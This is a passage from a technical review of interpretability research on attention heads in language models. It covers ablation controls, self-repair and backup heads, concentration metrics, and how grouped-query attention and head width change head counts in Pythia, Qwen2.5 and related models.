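In OLMo 1B, removing random heads changes little, as expected of a control, but in Pythia 1B the effect varies widely between draws. The worst random draw cut accuracy by 84%, to 0.65%, so those 11 heads would pass a test for whether a set carries 80% of the model's performance. This doesn't undermine the finding that removing three particular heads cuts accuracy by 94%, because three is far fewer than 11. However, the larger sets in the sweep, at cut-offs of 30 and 10, need to be compared with many random draws before we can learn much from their size.

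Xu tried to find out why accuracy rose to 36%. Removing only the attention sinks in the same layers didn't reproduce the rise. Neither did removing the two heads that seemed to distinguish this draw, or one head with several roles. When Xu kept these heads and removed the rest of the set, much of the rise remained.

For most of the other experiments, Xu relies on a single random draw and argues that this is enough when the draw has a small effect. This reasoning is weak because one draw that leaves accuracy nearly unchanged doesn't show that the next would do the same. In OLMoE, the single draw of four random heads lowered accuracy to 1.3%, but in Xu's repeated draws of four or more heads, accuracy never fell below 3.85% and usually rose. The two controls draw heads from different layers, so both results could be right, but the 1.3% may be due to an unlucky draw.

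The companion paper shows how much repeating a random control can change a result. In OLMo 1B, Xu removed the five heads that attend most to the repeated name in indirect object identification, and accuracy fell by 32 points. A single random control raised accuracy by 5 points, so Xu first described the heads' effect as infinitely larger than the control's. Over ten draws, the control lowered accuracy by an average of 6.6 points, with a standard deviation of 9.3, which made the heads' effect 4.8 times as large as the control's. Xu also warns that controls are especially erratic in the first two layers, which process the input for every task.

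A more gradual measure than accuracy would help, because a model can predict the wrong token while still scoring the correct one much higher than it would without its induction heads. In Xu's test on ordinary web text, removing OLMoE's four induction heads lowered the model's score for the correct token 13.5 times as much as removing random heads did, and lowered accuracy 7.5 times as much.

### The whole ablation curve

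Researchers can avoid a cut-off by removing heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and plotting performance at every step. Performance drops steeply and then levels off if the function depends on a few heads, but declines gradually if it is spread over many. Readers can then see whether a count of three or eleven heads falls at a bend in the curve or at an arbitrary point.

Two models are easiest to compare with two plots of the damage from removing heads, one against the number removed and one against the share of all heads removed. The models' curves should line up in the first plot if a core of fixed size performs the function, and in the second if the number of important heads grows in proportion to the total. A third curve, averaged over many random selections of heads, shows how much damage to expect from removing heads regardless of their importance.

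Yin and Steinhardt have much of the data this requires. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads from each of their 12 models and plotted few-shot accuracy at each step, with random heads for comparison. They also publish each model's total number of heads, so readers can convert the percentages into counts. The low end of the range doesn't work for the smallest model, where 1% is half a head, but it works well for the 1,024-head models, where 1% is about ten heads.

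When they remove only a few heads, function-vector heads matter far more than induction heads. As they remove more, the two curves converge because the two lists of heads increasingly overlap. Testing only one cut-off, such as the top 20%, could therefore miss the difference.

A summary such as heads-to-80% still needs a cut-off, but applies it to lost performance instead of a head's score, so the cut-off means roughly the same thing in every model that can do the task. The count still depends on which cut-off is chosen. In Pythia 1B, three heads account for 94% of induction accuracy, six for 99% and eleven for all of it. Giving the number of heads at several levels of lost performance would take one extra line in a table.

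### The effective number of heads

For a single number without a cut-off, one can borrow a formula that other fields use to measure concentration. If $s_i$ is the importance of head $i$, the effective number of heads is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

If one head has all the importance, this measure equals 1. If ten heads are equally important and the others do nothing, it equals 10. When importance is uneven, the result falls in between, and strong heads count for more than weak ones.

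In an invented example, a small model has four heads with an importance of 0.15 each, and a large model has two heads with 0.20 each and four with 0.05 each. In both models, the importances add up to 0.60 and their squares add up to 0.09, so the effective number of heads is $0.36/0.09 = 4$.

| Measure | Small model | Large model | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads above 0.10 | 4 | 2 | the core shrinks |
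| Heads above 0.04 | 4 | 6 | strong heads multiply |
| Effective number | 4 | 4 | no change |

The effective number also doesn't show that the large model concentrates more of the work in its top two heads. But it describes the overall spread, and a researcher can't choose the conclusion by changing the cut-off.

The effective number still depends on how one measures importance. In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, four heads recall the code word. Removing them one at a time lowers accuracy by 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 points, which gives an effective number of 2.0. Their selectivities for the code word are 42, 43, 76 and 95, which gives an effective number of 3.6. The larger figure is probably closer to the truth here, because removing all four together lowers accuracy by 69 points, nearly twice the sum of the separate losses. Self-repair by later components can also lower the scores from single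 removals.

Selectivity would be a very poor measure for other heads, however, because it has no upper limit. Xu lists four leading previous-token heads in Pythia 1B with selectivities of 98 million, 1.1 million, 770 and 374. Their effective number is 1.02, so the four count as about one head. Converting the selectivities into shares of attention gives the same four heads scores of about 100%, 100%, 75% and 60%, and an effective number of 3.8.

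Xu's participation ratio is related, but it describes the output of a single head and uses entropy instead of the formula above. Entropy gives more weight to small values, so applying it to each head's share of the total in the invented large model would give 4.8 instead of 4.

Heads that hurt performance need separate treatment, because negative scores would shrink the total and make the result hard to interpret. Noise is a bigger problem when comparing models of different sizes. Suppose a 144-head model and a 1,024-head model each have four heads with an importance of 0.15, and measurement error gives every other head a score of 0.001. The effective number is then about 6 in the smaller model and 29 in the larger one, even though only four heads matter in each. Before calculating the effective number, a researcher would have to estimate the score an irrelevant head gets by chance and subtract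 it from every head's score.

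## Whether the extra heads are working parts or spares

When a larger model has more heads that can perform a function, the extra heads may share the work or may be spares that matter only if others fail. Removing heads one at a time can't distinguish these cases, because a head can look unimportant in either one.

### Removing one head or the whole group

In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, removing all four first-layer heads that recall the code word does nearly twice as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Accuracy falls to 15%, close to the 13% that remains after removing all 16 heads in the layer. The joint effect is just as large later in training, when removing the four heads cuts accuracy from 99.5% to 17.3%.

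This doesn't prove that any of the four is a spare, because accuracy measures only whether the right answer comes first. Suppose four heads each add 1 unit to the score of the right code word, and the best wrong one scores 2. Removing any one head leaves the right word ahead by 3 to 2, so accuracy stays the same even though all four heads contributed equally. Removing three puts the wrong word ahead. Measuring the score would show a drop of 1 unit for each head removed, whereas removing a true spare would leave the score unchanged unless the head it backs up was already gone.

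A head that is unnecessary for one function may be essential for others. Removing the four recall heads raises the model's prediction error on ordinary stories from 1.71 to 1.82, but removing the whole layer raises it to 3.96. This suggests that the other 12 heads, which contribute almost nothing to recalling the code word, help a great deal in predicting ordinary stories.

In another version of this model, trained from a different random start, two groups of four heads matter, one in the first layer and one in the last two layers. Accuracy falls from 52.6% to 25.1% without the first group and to 27.3% without the second. If either group were a full spare for the other, removing one would do little damage, so both probably contribute. But Xu doesn't report removing both groups together, or removing four other first-layer heads from this version for comparison. The version with two groups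 also did better on harder examples with longer gaps and distracting words (66% against 33%). This hints that the additional heads are useful, but two models are too few to establish it.

### Where the idea of spare heads came from

The observation that most heads are dispensable dates to two studies from 2019. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from an English-to-French translation model. The encoder, which reads the English sentence, has 96 heads. Removing them one at a time changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount in only eight cases, and in four of those the quality improved. In many layers, one head was enough if the rest of the model stayed intact.

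Michel and colleagues also removed many heads together from across the whole model, starting with those that seemed least important. Quality dropped sharply after 20% of the heads were gone. BERT, a model that reads a whole sentence at once, could lose 40% when trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Tests that removed only one head would have suggested that more than 90% of the encoder's heads were spare, far more than the model could lose together.

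Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU. BLEU compares translations with human ones on a 100-point scale. Their method multiplies each head's output by an adjustable gate and penalizes the model for every gate that stays open. Heads with clear roles, such as attending to a neighboring word or linking a verb to its object, were removed last. But the encoder kept training while the gates closed, so the surviving heads could learn to take over the work of those being removed. The experiment therefore shows how few heads the task needs, but it doesn't measure how many the original model was using.

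Later work has extended the observation to models that generate text, including OPT-66B, where most heads are removable for a given task. It has also weakened the case that removable heads are spares. As Xu's first layer illustrates, a head that one task doesn't need may matter for another. And removing a head may do little damage because later components compensate for the loss, which researchers call self-repair.

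### How self-repair works

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair on ordinary text in seven models: Pythia 160M, 410M and 1B, three sizes of GPT-2, and Llama-7B. They first calculate a head's direct effect (DE), which is how much its output adds to the score of the correct next token. Then they replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text, run the rest of the model, and compare the change in the score with the change in the direct effect:

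$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{score} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

Many heads in the later layers of all seven models showed self-repair. It was usually incomplete, so removing a head still did some damage on average. It also varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes it was close to zero, and sometimes it more than made up for the missing head, so the model predicted better without it. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair at every size they tested but reported no trend with size.

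They identified two mechanisms. One is the final normalization, in which the model divides its running representation by a number $S$ proportional to the representation's length. Removing a head usually makes the representation shorter, so the new divisor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains counts for more. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it but this step,

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

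Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the score falls by 0.21. The 2% change in length has masked more than half of the 0.5 drop from losing the head's contribution.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on average, normalization offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. They consider the figure rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. Normalization scales all the scores together, so it can make a head look less important when researchers measure scores, but it has essentially no effect on which token ranks first.

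In the other mechanism, neurons in the feed-forward blocks partly cancel what earlier heads write. If a head adds 1 unit to a token's score and these neurons subtract 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the score falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this cancellation. For one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive of the block's 11,008 neurons offset at least 10% of the head's effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that respond vary from prompt to prompt.

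Neither mechanism requires a spare head. A model could show strong self-repair even if no two of its heads did the same job, so self-repair alone is poor evidence that extra heads are spares.

Rushing and Nanda also mention that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired, although they describe this as anecdotal. If this holds up, Xu's counts of 3 to 11 induction heads probably aren't missing many spares. Xu's experiments on Pythia 410M also suggest that induction heads don't back one another up, because removing three of the model's eleven destroyed most of its accuracy.

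### Heads that switch on and heads that ease off

Spare heads seem to exist in at least one well-studied case. In GPT-2 Small, three "name mover" heads copy the right name into the answer in indirect object identification, where the model must complete a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the right name's lead over the other name is normally 2.57, and that removing all three heads lowers it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual removals added together. A count of the heads that copy names would therefore be 3 or 11, depending on whether it includes the backups.

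Gong and colleagues prove that no score based on a head's individual behavior in the intact model can always distinguish a dormant backup from a head that does nothing. They therefore remove the known heads first, then measure how much more damage removing each remaining head does than it did before. This ranks a true backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single removals. When they first removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40%, so the method isn't just finding heads that react to any disturbance. The method also improved circuits in eight models outside the GPT-2 family, but Gong and colleagues don't compare the number of backups across model sizes.

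*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair comes from "counterweights" rather than dormant heads. Counterweights already push against the answer in the intact model and push less when there is less to oppose. On the same task, all seven heads that fit the paper's proposed law are counterweights, though the heads that don't fit it could still include dormant backups. Removing a counterweight alone should raise the right answer's score, while removing a dormant backup alone should leave it unchanged.

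### Repair shrinks as Pythia grows

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that larger models recover less well from losing attention heads. If the additional heads were mostly spares, larger models should recover better. The researchers tested six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on indirect object identification. They removed the heads that retrieve the right name, starting with those that contribute most. Because the top ten heads contribute different amounts in each model, they compared the models at the point where the removed heads had contributed 0.5 units to the right name's lead.

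| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Total heads | 384 | 1,440 |
| Contribution removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored because other heads suppress the answer less | about 0.37 | about 0.05 |
| Restored by all other components and normalization | about 0.19 | about 0.07 |
| Loss that remains | none (a gain of 0.05) | 0.38 |

The smaller model recovers completely, while about three quarters of the damage remains in the larger one. Both intact models have leads of roughly 4 units, so a loss of 0.5 is comparable for both.

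Most of the smaller model's recovery comes from copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of a word the model is already predicting. These heads aren't spares, because they are already active in the intact model. They subtract about 1.1 units from the right name's lead in the 410M model, compared with 0.2 in the 12B model, so the smaller model can regain much more of that lead when the suppression weakens.

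Gupta and colleagues also removed heads contributing about 0.8 units and measured how much the remaining heads increased their contributions, which is closer to a test for spares. The other heads replaced about 80% of what was still missing in Pythia 410M, but only about 9% in Pythia 12B. The drop comes between 1.4B and 2.8B, where the number of heads jumps from 384 to 1,024, so the models in this family with more heads get less help from them.

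This is the best evidence available on whether spare heads multiply, and it suggests that they don't. However, it covers only one task, and the measure adds up increases and decreases, so large opposing changes could cancel out. Some heads in the 12B model still compensate, and not every model with many heads recovers poorly. In GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads, removing the top ten retrieval heads triggered 0.97 units of repair, about half of it from heads and feed-forward blocks outside the suppression group.

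### Ambiguous words in a small and a larger model

*Start Making Sense(s)* seems to support the opposite conclusion. It examines how Pythia 14M and 410M use context to interpret words such as "lamb", which means different things in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". It tests how well the distance between a model's representations of a word in two sentences predicts people's ratings of how related the meanings are. The distance explains 15% of the variation in those ratings for the 14M model and 52% for the 410M model.

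The researchers found heads that attend from an ambiguous word to the clue that clarifies it, then changed the sentences to see whether the heads still attended to the clue. In the 14M model, only one of the two main heads did so when extra words came between, as in "friendly sort of lamb". Almost entirely different heads attended to the clue when it was a verb or a noun instead of an adjective. In the 410M model, several heads kept attending to the clue after both kinds of change.

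Disabling a head did much less damage in the 410M model than in the 14M model, even though the larger model's heads were more robust. The researchers set a head's query and key matrices to zero, so that where it attends no longer depends on the text. This reduced the explained variation by about 0.03 in the 14M model and 0.001 in the 410M model. The researchers suggest that the larger model's heads overlap in function, so the remaining heads compensate when one is disabled.

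Much of the gap in damage between the two models would exist even without overlap between heads, though overlap is plausible. The smaller model has 24 heads and the larger one 384, so if every head contributed equally and none overlapped, disabling one would do one-sixteenth as much damage in the larger model. The smaller model's figure also includes trials with two heads disabled, which raises the expected difference to about 21-fold. This estimate is crude because the researchers chose heads that seemed important.

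The two figures also come from different measurements. The 0.03 was measured at the 14M model's best layer, which contains the disabled heads, so later layers could not have repaired the damage. The 0.001 is an average over all layers of the 410M model. In that model's best layer, the last of 24, disabling the heads had no reliable effect. All six disabled heads are in the first quarter of the model, and the damage was clearest in the first half, so later layers may have recovered the meaning in another way, which wouldn't require duplicate heads.

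The choice of heads could matter too. The researchers picked the six in the 410M model largely for how well they performed on altered sentences, then tested them on the original sentences, where other heads may do more. They also disabled these heads one at a time. Disabling all six together would test redundancy much better, because if the heads overlap, removing them together should do far more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

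### What each hypothesis predicts about removing groups

Suppose a 1,024-head model has six very strong heads for a function and 37 weaker ones that also pass the test. Removing all 43 should destroy the function whether the weaker heads are working parts or spares. Removing each group separately would show what the weaker heads do.

| Role of the 37 weaker heads | Loss from removing the six | Loss from removing the 37 |
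|---|---|---|
| They share the work | partial | partial |
| They are spares | small | small |
| They do nothing for this function | nearly total | none |

The version of the dedicated-heads hypothesis in which larger models use more heads per function predicts the first row. It also predicts that removing a fixed number of top heads does less damage as models grow, even after correcting for self-repair. Similarly, *Written Once, Read Differently* found that the top ten heads carried a smaller share of the effect in larger models.

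The stable-core hypothesis predicts the last row at every model size, and Xu's induction results look most like that row. The hypothesis could also be consistent with the middle row, because a small core might perform the whole function in the intact model while the number of spares grows. A researcher who counted every head that must be removed to destroy the function would then mistake a stable core for dedicated heads. GPT-2 Small's name movers fit this pattern, but Gupta and colleagues' results make it less likely that spares account for the additional heads in larger Pythia models.

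If larger models reuse the same heads across more tasks, removing the six heads should also damage more tasks in a larger model than in a smaller one. The damage should be greater than that from removing six random heads, and the removal should not ruin the model's predictions on ordinary text.

To compare these predictions fairly, researchers would need to re-rank the heads after each removal, as Gong and colleagues' method allows, so that backups show up once the heads they replace are gone. They would also need to measure both scores and accuracy, and hold the final normalization fixed so that a change in scale isn't mistaken for a spare head.

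## How head width and shared keys and values change the count

Many of these counts come from Pythia models, which give every attention head its own keys and values. Most recent open models share keys and values between heads, which makes it less clear what counts as one head. Models also differ in how wide their heads are. Venkatesh argues that the design of the attention layer is a better predictor than the number of parameters of how many heads a function depends on. The counts differ a lot between designs, but much of the difference may come from what the experiment removes as "a head".

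### Heads that share keys and values

In standard multi-head attention, head $i$ computes

$$\text{head}_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_i,$$

where $Q_i$, $K_i$ and $V_i$ hold its queries, keys and values for all the tokens. To generate text, a model has to keep the keys and values of every earlier token in memory. Grouped-query attention saves memory by dividing a layer's $h$ query heads among a smaller number $n$ of key-value heads:

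$$\text{head}_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_g^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_g, \qquad g = \lfloor i/r \rfloor, \qquad r = h/n.$$

Here $r$ is the number of query heads in a group, and numbering starts at 0. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads and 4 key-value heads in each layer, so query heads 0 to 6 share one set of keys and values, heads 7 to 13 share the next, and so on. Most open-weight models now use this design, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, according to *PeekKV* (2026).

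Query heads in the same group can still do different work, because each has its own queries and can attend to different tokens. Each also has its own part of the output projection, so the layer's output is still an exact sum of the query heads' contributions. A researcher can therefore remove one query head without removing the others in its group. In *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling*, adding query heads to a 1.2-billion-parameter model lowered the loss more than adding the same number of key-value heads. That is some reason to count query heads rather than key-value heads. The choice changes the total by a factor of seven for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 784 query heads and 112 key-value heads.

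### Pythia and Qwen2.5 compared

Venkatesh measured heads-to-80% in three Pythia models, which use multi-head attention, and three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were continuing a repeated pattern of random tokens, indirect object identification, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For fact recall, the table uses only facts that all three models in a family know.

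| Model | Query heads | Key-value heads | Induction | Indirect object identification | Shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 144 | more than 20 | 5 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 384 | 22 | 2 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 1,024 | 28 | 3 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 48 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 56 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 112 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Within Pythia, how the count changes with model size depends on the task. For induction, it rises from 22 heads at 1.4B to 28 at 6.9B, which Venkatesh describes as the circuit becoming more distributed. But the total number of heads grows by a factor of 2.7, so the share of heads counted falls from 5.7% to 2.7%. For indirect object identification, the smallest model has the highest count. For shared facts, the count falls and then rises.

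Pythia 160M, the smallest model, scored below chance on this induction test. It had no above-chance accuracy to lose when heads were removed, so its result doesn't tell us how many induction heads it has. The model may still have some. Removing two heads sharply lowered its accuracy in Xu's experiments, and *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also tracks induction scores across its heads.

The factual counts depend heavily on which facts Venkatesh used. When Venkatesh tested each Pythia model on all the facts it could recall, rather than only those the whole family could recall, the counts were 135, 36 and 4. Pythia 6.9B therefore needs only 4 removals on this larger set, compared with 93 on the shared facts. The shared facts are easier, and the model favors the right answer by a wider margin on them (1.10 units against 0.65). Accuracy changes only when that margin disappears, so easy facts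 should survive more removals even if the same heads recall them. This probably explains part of the gap, but a margin less than twice as wide seems too small to explain a 23-fold difference.

The clearest comparison across families is between Pythia 1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pythia needs 22 removals for induction, 50 for shared facts and 2 for indirect object identification, while Qwen needs 6, 1 and 1. None of the three Pythia models needs more than five removals for indirect object identification, so that task is an exception to Venkatesh's claim that circuits in models with multi-head attention spread across tens to hundreds of heads.

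Even that small difference is uncertain. On Venkatesh's sentences, Pythia 1.4B scores the right name only 0.41 units above the wrong one, which makes it about 1.5 times as likely. Gupta and colleagues measured leads of roughly 4 units for Pythia 410M and 12B on the same task, so Venkatesh's sentences seem to elicit the skill only weakly. Venkatesh also scored the heads on just 20 sentences. For the top head in each Qwen2.5 model, the damage measured this way differs by 0.24 to 0.54 units from the damage reported in a separate check. The best heads in the Pythia models score only 0.11 to 0.25, so errors of that size could easily put them in the wrong order, and more heads would then have to be removed before the damage reaches 80%.

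A function can also have a count of one when it depends on many heads. If ten heads form a chain and each needs the output of the one before, removing any one of them breaks the function. Heads-to-80% measures how few removals break a function, whereas the circuits that Tigges and colleagues found include everything needed to perform it. Circuits for indirect object identification can therefore grow with model size in Pythia even though heads-to-80% is lower in the two larger models than in the smallest.

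### What one removal takes away

Venkatesh's method removes a head by zeroing values. In a Qwen2.5 model, several query heads read the same values, so zeroing them disables the whole group. Venkatesh notes this and treats it as the reason that circuits in these models are concentrated. It also makes one removal in Qwen2.5 a much larger intervention than one in Pythia. *Periodic Weak Spots* (2026) gives a similar example from its own models. In a layer with 16 query heads and 4 key-value heads, one knockout replaces the outputs of four query heads, or all 16 if the layer has a single key-value head.

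The list of top heads supports this reading. In every Qwen2.5 model, the five heads with the highest scores for indirect object identification are numbered consecutively in one layer and belong to one group that shares keys and values. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, they are heads 6 to 10 of the first layer, and their group is heads 6 to 11. We would expect this pattern if removing any head in the group had the same effect.

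The comparison looks quite different when counted in query heads. The next table converts the induction results, assuming that each removal in Qwen2.5 disables a full group. The exact number depends on how many of the removed heads shared a group.

| Model | Reported removals | Query heads disabled | Share of query heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 22 | 22 | 5.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 28 | 28 | 2.7% |
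| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 7 or 14 | 2.1% or 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 | 6 to 36 | 1.8% to 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 7 to 42 | 0.9% to 5.4% |

The ranges for the two larger Qwen2.5 models include the Pythia values, so we can't conclude that induction uses fewer query heads in Qwen2.5. For indirect object identification, the single removal disables six or seven query heads, which is more than had to be disabled in any Pythia model. Only the difference for shared facts is too large for grouping to explain.

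These conversions don't give the number of strong heads either. One query head in the group might produce the whole effect while the other five or six contribute nothing. To find out, Venkatesh would have to zero each query head's output separately, just before the output projection.

### A bottleneck in the first layer

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the removals that break indirect object identification and factual recall are both in the first layer, and the top heads for the two tasks belong to the same group. Venkatesh interprets this as a bottleneck that carries both circuits. A simpler explanation is that the first layer prepares every token for the rest of the model, so disabling a quarter or half of its heads damages almost everything.

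Results from other models are a reason to take this seriously. In Xu's 51-million-parameter model, removing the first layer more than doubled the prediction error on ordinary stories. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) zeroed each of the 16 heads in a four-layer toy model. Once the model had learned its task, zeroing any first-layer head raised the loss by 3.1 to 3.7 units. The paper cautions that replacing each head's output with its average would give a more faithful estimate than zeroing.

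General damage would also explain why Venkatesh found the same top heads for easy and hard facts in Qwen2.5. Venkatesh presents this stability as an advantage for monitoring models, but it may only mean that every task needs those heads. The control removals were in other layers, so they can't show whether the first layer is special to these tasks. Measuring the loss on unrelated text after the same removal would be a better control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared removing a task's own circuit with removing the circuits of other tasks in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models. On average, removing the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more with one method of finding circuits, and by 5.4 points more with the other.

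Replacing a head's output with its output on a different prompt, known as activation patching, avoids much of this problem. Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, explains why patching and removal can disagree. In a simplified model, suppose a component adds $a$ to the answer's score on prompt A and $b$ on prompt B. Then, for prompt B,

$$\text{change from patching in A} = a-b, \qquad \text{change from removal} = -b.$$

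If the component adds 2 units on both prompts, patching changes nothing, but removing it lowers the score by 2. A first-layer head that prepares tokens the same way for both prompts would behave like this.

Khemais used patching to search for the indirect object identification circuit in an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B. One component appeared in the circuits for all five sentences tested, while others varied. For three of the sentences, removing two components in different layers together had an effect that their separate effects didn't predict. This suggests a circuit of several parts across the model rather than a single bottleneck, although five sentences is a small sample.

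General damage doesn't explain all of these results. After the first-layer removal, Qwen2.5-1.5B scores the wrong name 1.03 units higher than the right one, whereas a model that could no longer process names at all should score them about equally. General damage also doesn't explain the result in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the top heads for indirect object identification are in the last layer.

The smallest Qwen2.5 model also matters for Venkatesh's claim that factual recall undergoes a "phase transition" between 0.5B and 1.5B, collapsing into a single bottleneck. The number of removals needed to break factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B is given as eight in the paper's text but one in its results table. The count falls as the model grows only if eight is correct. Otherwise, only the location changes. The text also describes a partial backup pathway in this model, which fits eight better. Even if eight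 is correct, only one model lies below the supposed transition, which isn't enough to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

The evidence for the bottleneck in the larger models has a similar problem. According to the text, removing one first-layer key-value head destroys 97.2% of factual accuracy in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 92.8% in Qwen2.5-7B, but the table lists the same figures as the result of removing all the heads in that layer. If the table is right, these figures don't show that removing one key-value head is enough to cause the loss.

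### Whether grouped-query attention is the cause

The two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training method. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says only matched models trained with and without grouped-query attention could isolate its effect. In the factual recall tests, Pythia models completed sentences while Qwen2.5 models answered questions, and the shared set had 84 facts for Pythia and 230 for Qwen2.5.

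Even within Qwen2.5, something besides the number of heads affects the result. The 0.5B and 1.5B models both have 336 query heads, but the count for induction is two removals in the 0.5B model and six in the 1.5B model.

Independent evidence indicates that induction is spread across many heads in models with standard attention. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) removed the five heads with the strongest induction attention from each of several models. This eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the improvement that a model gets when a block of random tokens repeats. The reduction was smallest in GPT-2 Large (3.6%) and GPT-2 Medium (4.7%). The paper describes this as the larger models compensating for the removed heads.

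In Pythia 2.8B, the same paper identified a group of 443 heads whose removal eliminated 97.1% of the improvement, compared with 2.9% for the same number of heads drawn from the rest of the model. Removing a different set from the same layers, only half of which overlapped with the group, still eliminated 90.5%, so the result doesn't show that induction needs all 443.

These results agree better with Venkatesh's 22 to 28 heads than with Xu's 3 to 11. Differences in the measures probably explain some of the disagreement. The accuracies in Xu's test started so low that a modest loss of ability could reduce them to zero, whereas prediction error can keep rising as more heads are removed. Venkatesh also seems to have ranked heads for induction by their attention rather than by the damage from removing them, so the list may include heads that attend to the right token but contribute little.

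In Bayram's four models, grouped-query attention doesn't go with a smaller share of retrieval heads. The shares in the two models that use it, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, fall between those in the two that use multi-head attention, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-2-7B. We would expect smaller shares if grouped-query attention concentrated functions into fewer heads. Bayram scored each query head by its own attention, so grouping couldn't affect the unit of counting. Retrieval is only one function, but this result is a good reason to suspect that the concentration in Qwen2.5 comes partly from Venkatesh's method.

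Sharing might instead affect where heads form. In multi-head latent attention, all the heads in a layer build their keys and values from one compressed vector. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) examined a small model of this kind and found five induction heads among its 192, all in the same layer. The paper suggests that the shared vector makes it efficient for them to form together. Five of 192 is 2.6%, close to the 2.3% across Xu's five models, so the proportion looks ordinary, though the concentration in one layer looks unusual. But the tests differ and this is only one model, so the similar proportions could be a coincidence.

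### The same parameters in fewer, wider heads

Unlike the comparison between Pythia and Qwen2.5, the experiment by Tokui and colleagues was controlled, but it varied head width rather than the sharing of keys and values. They trained models with 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters from scratch. At each size, they kept the data and total attention width the same and divided that width into many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. All the models use grouped-query attention with four query heads per key-value head.

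Three quarters of the layers can attend only to the latest 512 tokens, so the researchers looked for retrieval heads in the remaining quarter. They counted a head if its retrieval score was at least 0.1, the cut-off that Wu and colleagues used. The table gives the results for the 0.6-billion-parameter models after training on long texts, with three runs of each design. The shares for the two wider designs are the counts divided by the number of heads.

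| Head width | Heads that could qualify | Retrieval heads in each run | Average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 9, 6, 6 | 7.0 | 7.3% |
| 256 | 48 | 7, 9, 9 | 8.3 | 17.4% |
| 512 | 24 | 9, 4, 6 | 6.3 | 26.4% |

As heads get wider and fewer, the average number of retrieval heads barely changes, so their share of all heads more than triples. The differences in the average are smaller than the variation between runs of the same design. If the share stayed constant, 7 retrieval heads out of 96 would become 3.5 out of 48 and 1.75 out of 24, but every run with wider heads had more than that. For a given number of parameters, the number of retrieval heads therefore appears fixed rather than proportional to the total number of heads.

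This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that about 5% of heads are retrieval heads in models of very different sizes. Both results could be right if the count depends on something other than the number of heads that also grows with the model. Tokui and colleagues point out that most open model families add heads as they grow but keep each head the same width. Parameters and heads therefore increase together, so a count that followed parameters could look like a constant share of heads.

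The 3-billion-parameter models could help test this. With heads of width 128, the number of heads that could qualify as retrieval heads rises from 96 at 0.6B to 320 at 3B. The larger model would have about 23 retrieval heads if their share stayed constant and about 7 if there were a stable core. With heads of width 512, the larger model has only 80 heads that could qualify, fewer than the smaller model has at width 128. Comparing these two models would help separate the effect of parameters from that of the number of heads. Tokui and colleagues report that the count is also similar across widths at 3B, but they don't compare the two sizes with each other. They trained each 3B design only once, and runs of the same design at 0.6B gave between four and nine retrieval heads, so a small difference between sizes would be weak evidence.

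The wider heads also seem to work better. On 13 long-context tasks scored from 0 to 100, the 0.6B models averaged 31, 35 and 41 as width rose, and the 3B models averaged 36, 37 and 51. Prediction error on ordinary text hardly changed with width. Widening only the queries and keys helped more than widening only the values, which suggests that narrow heads are mainly limited in finding the right position. Counting a head of width 128 and one of width 512 as equal therefore ignores a difference in what each can do.

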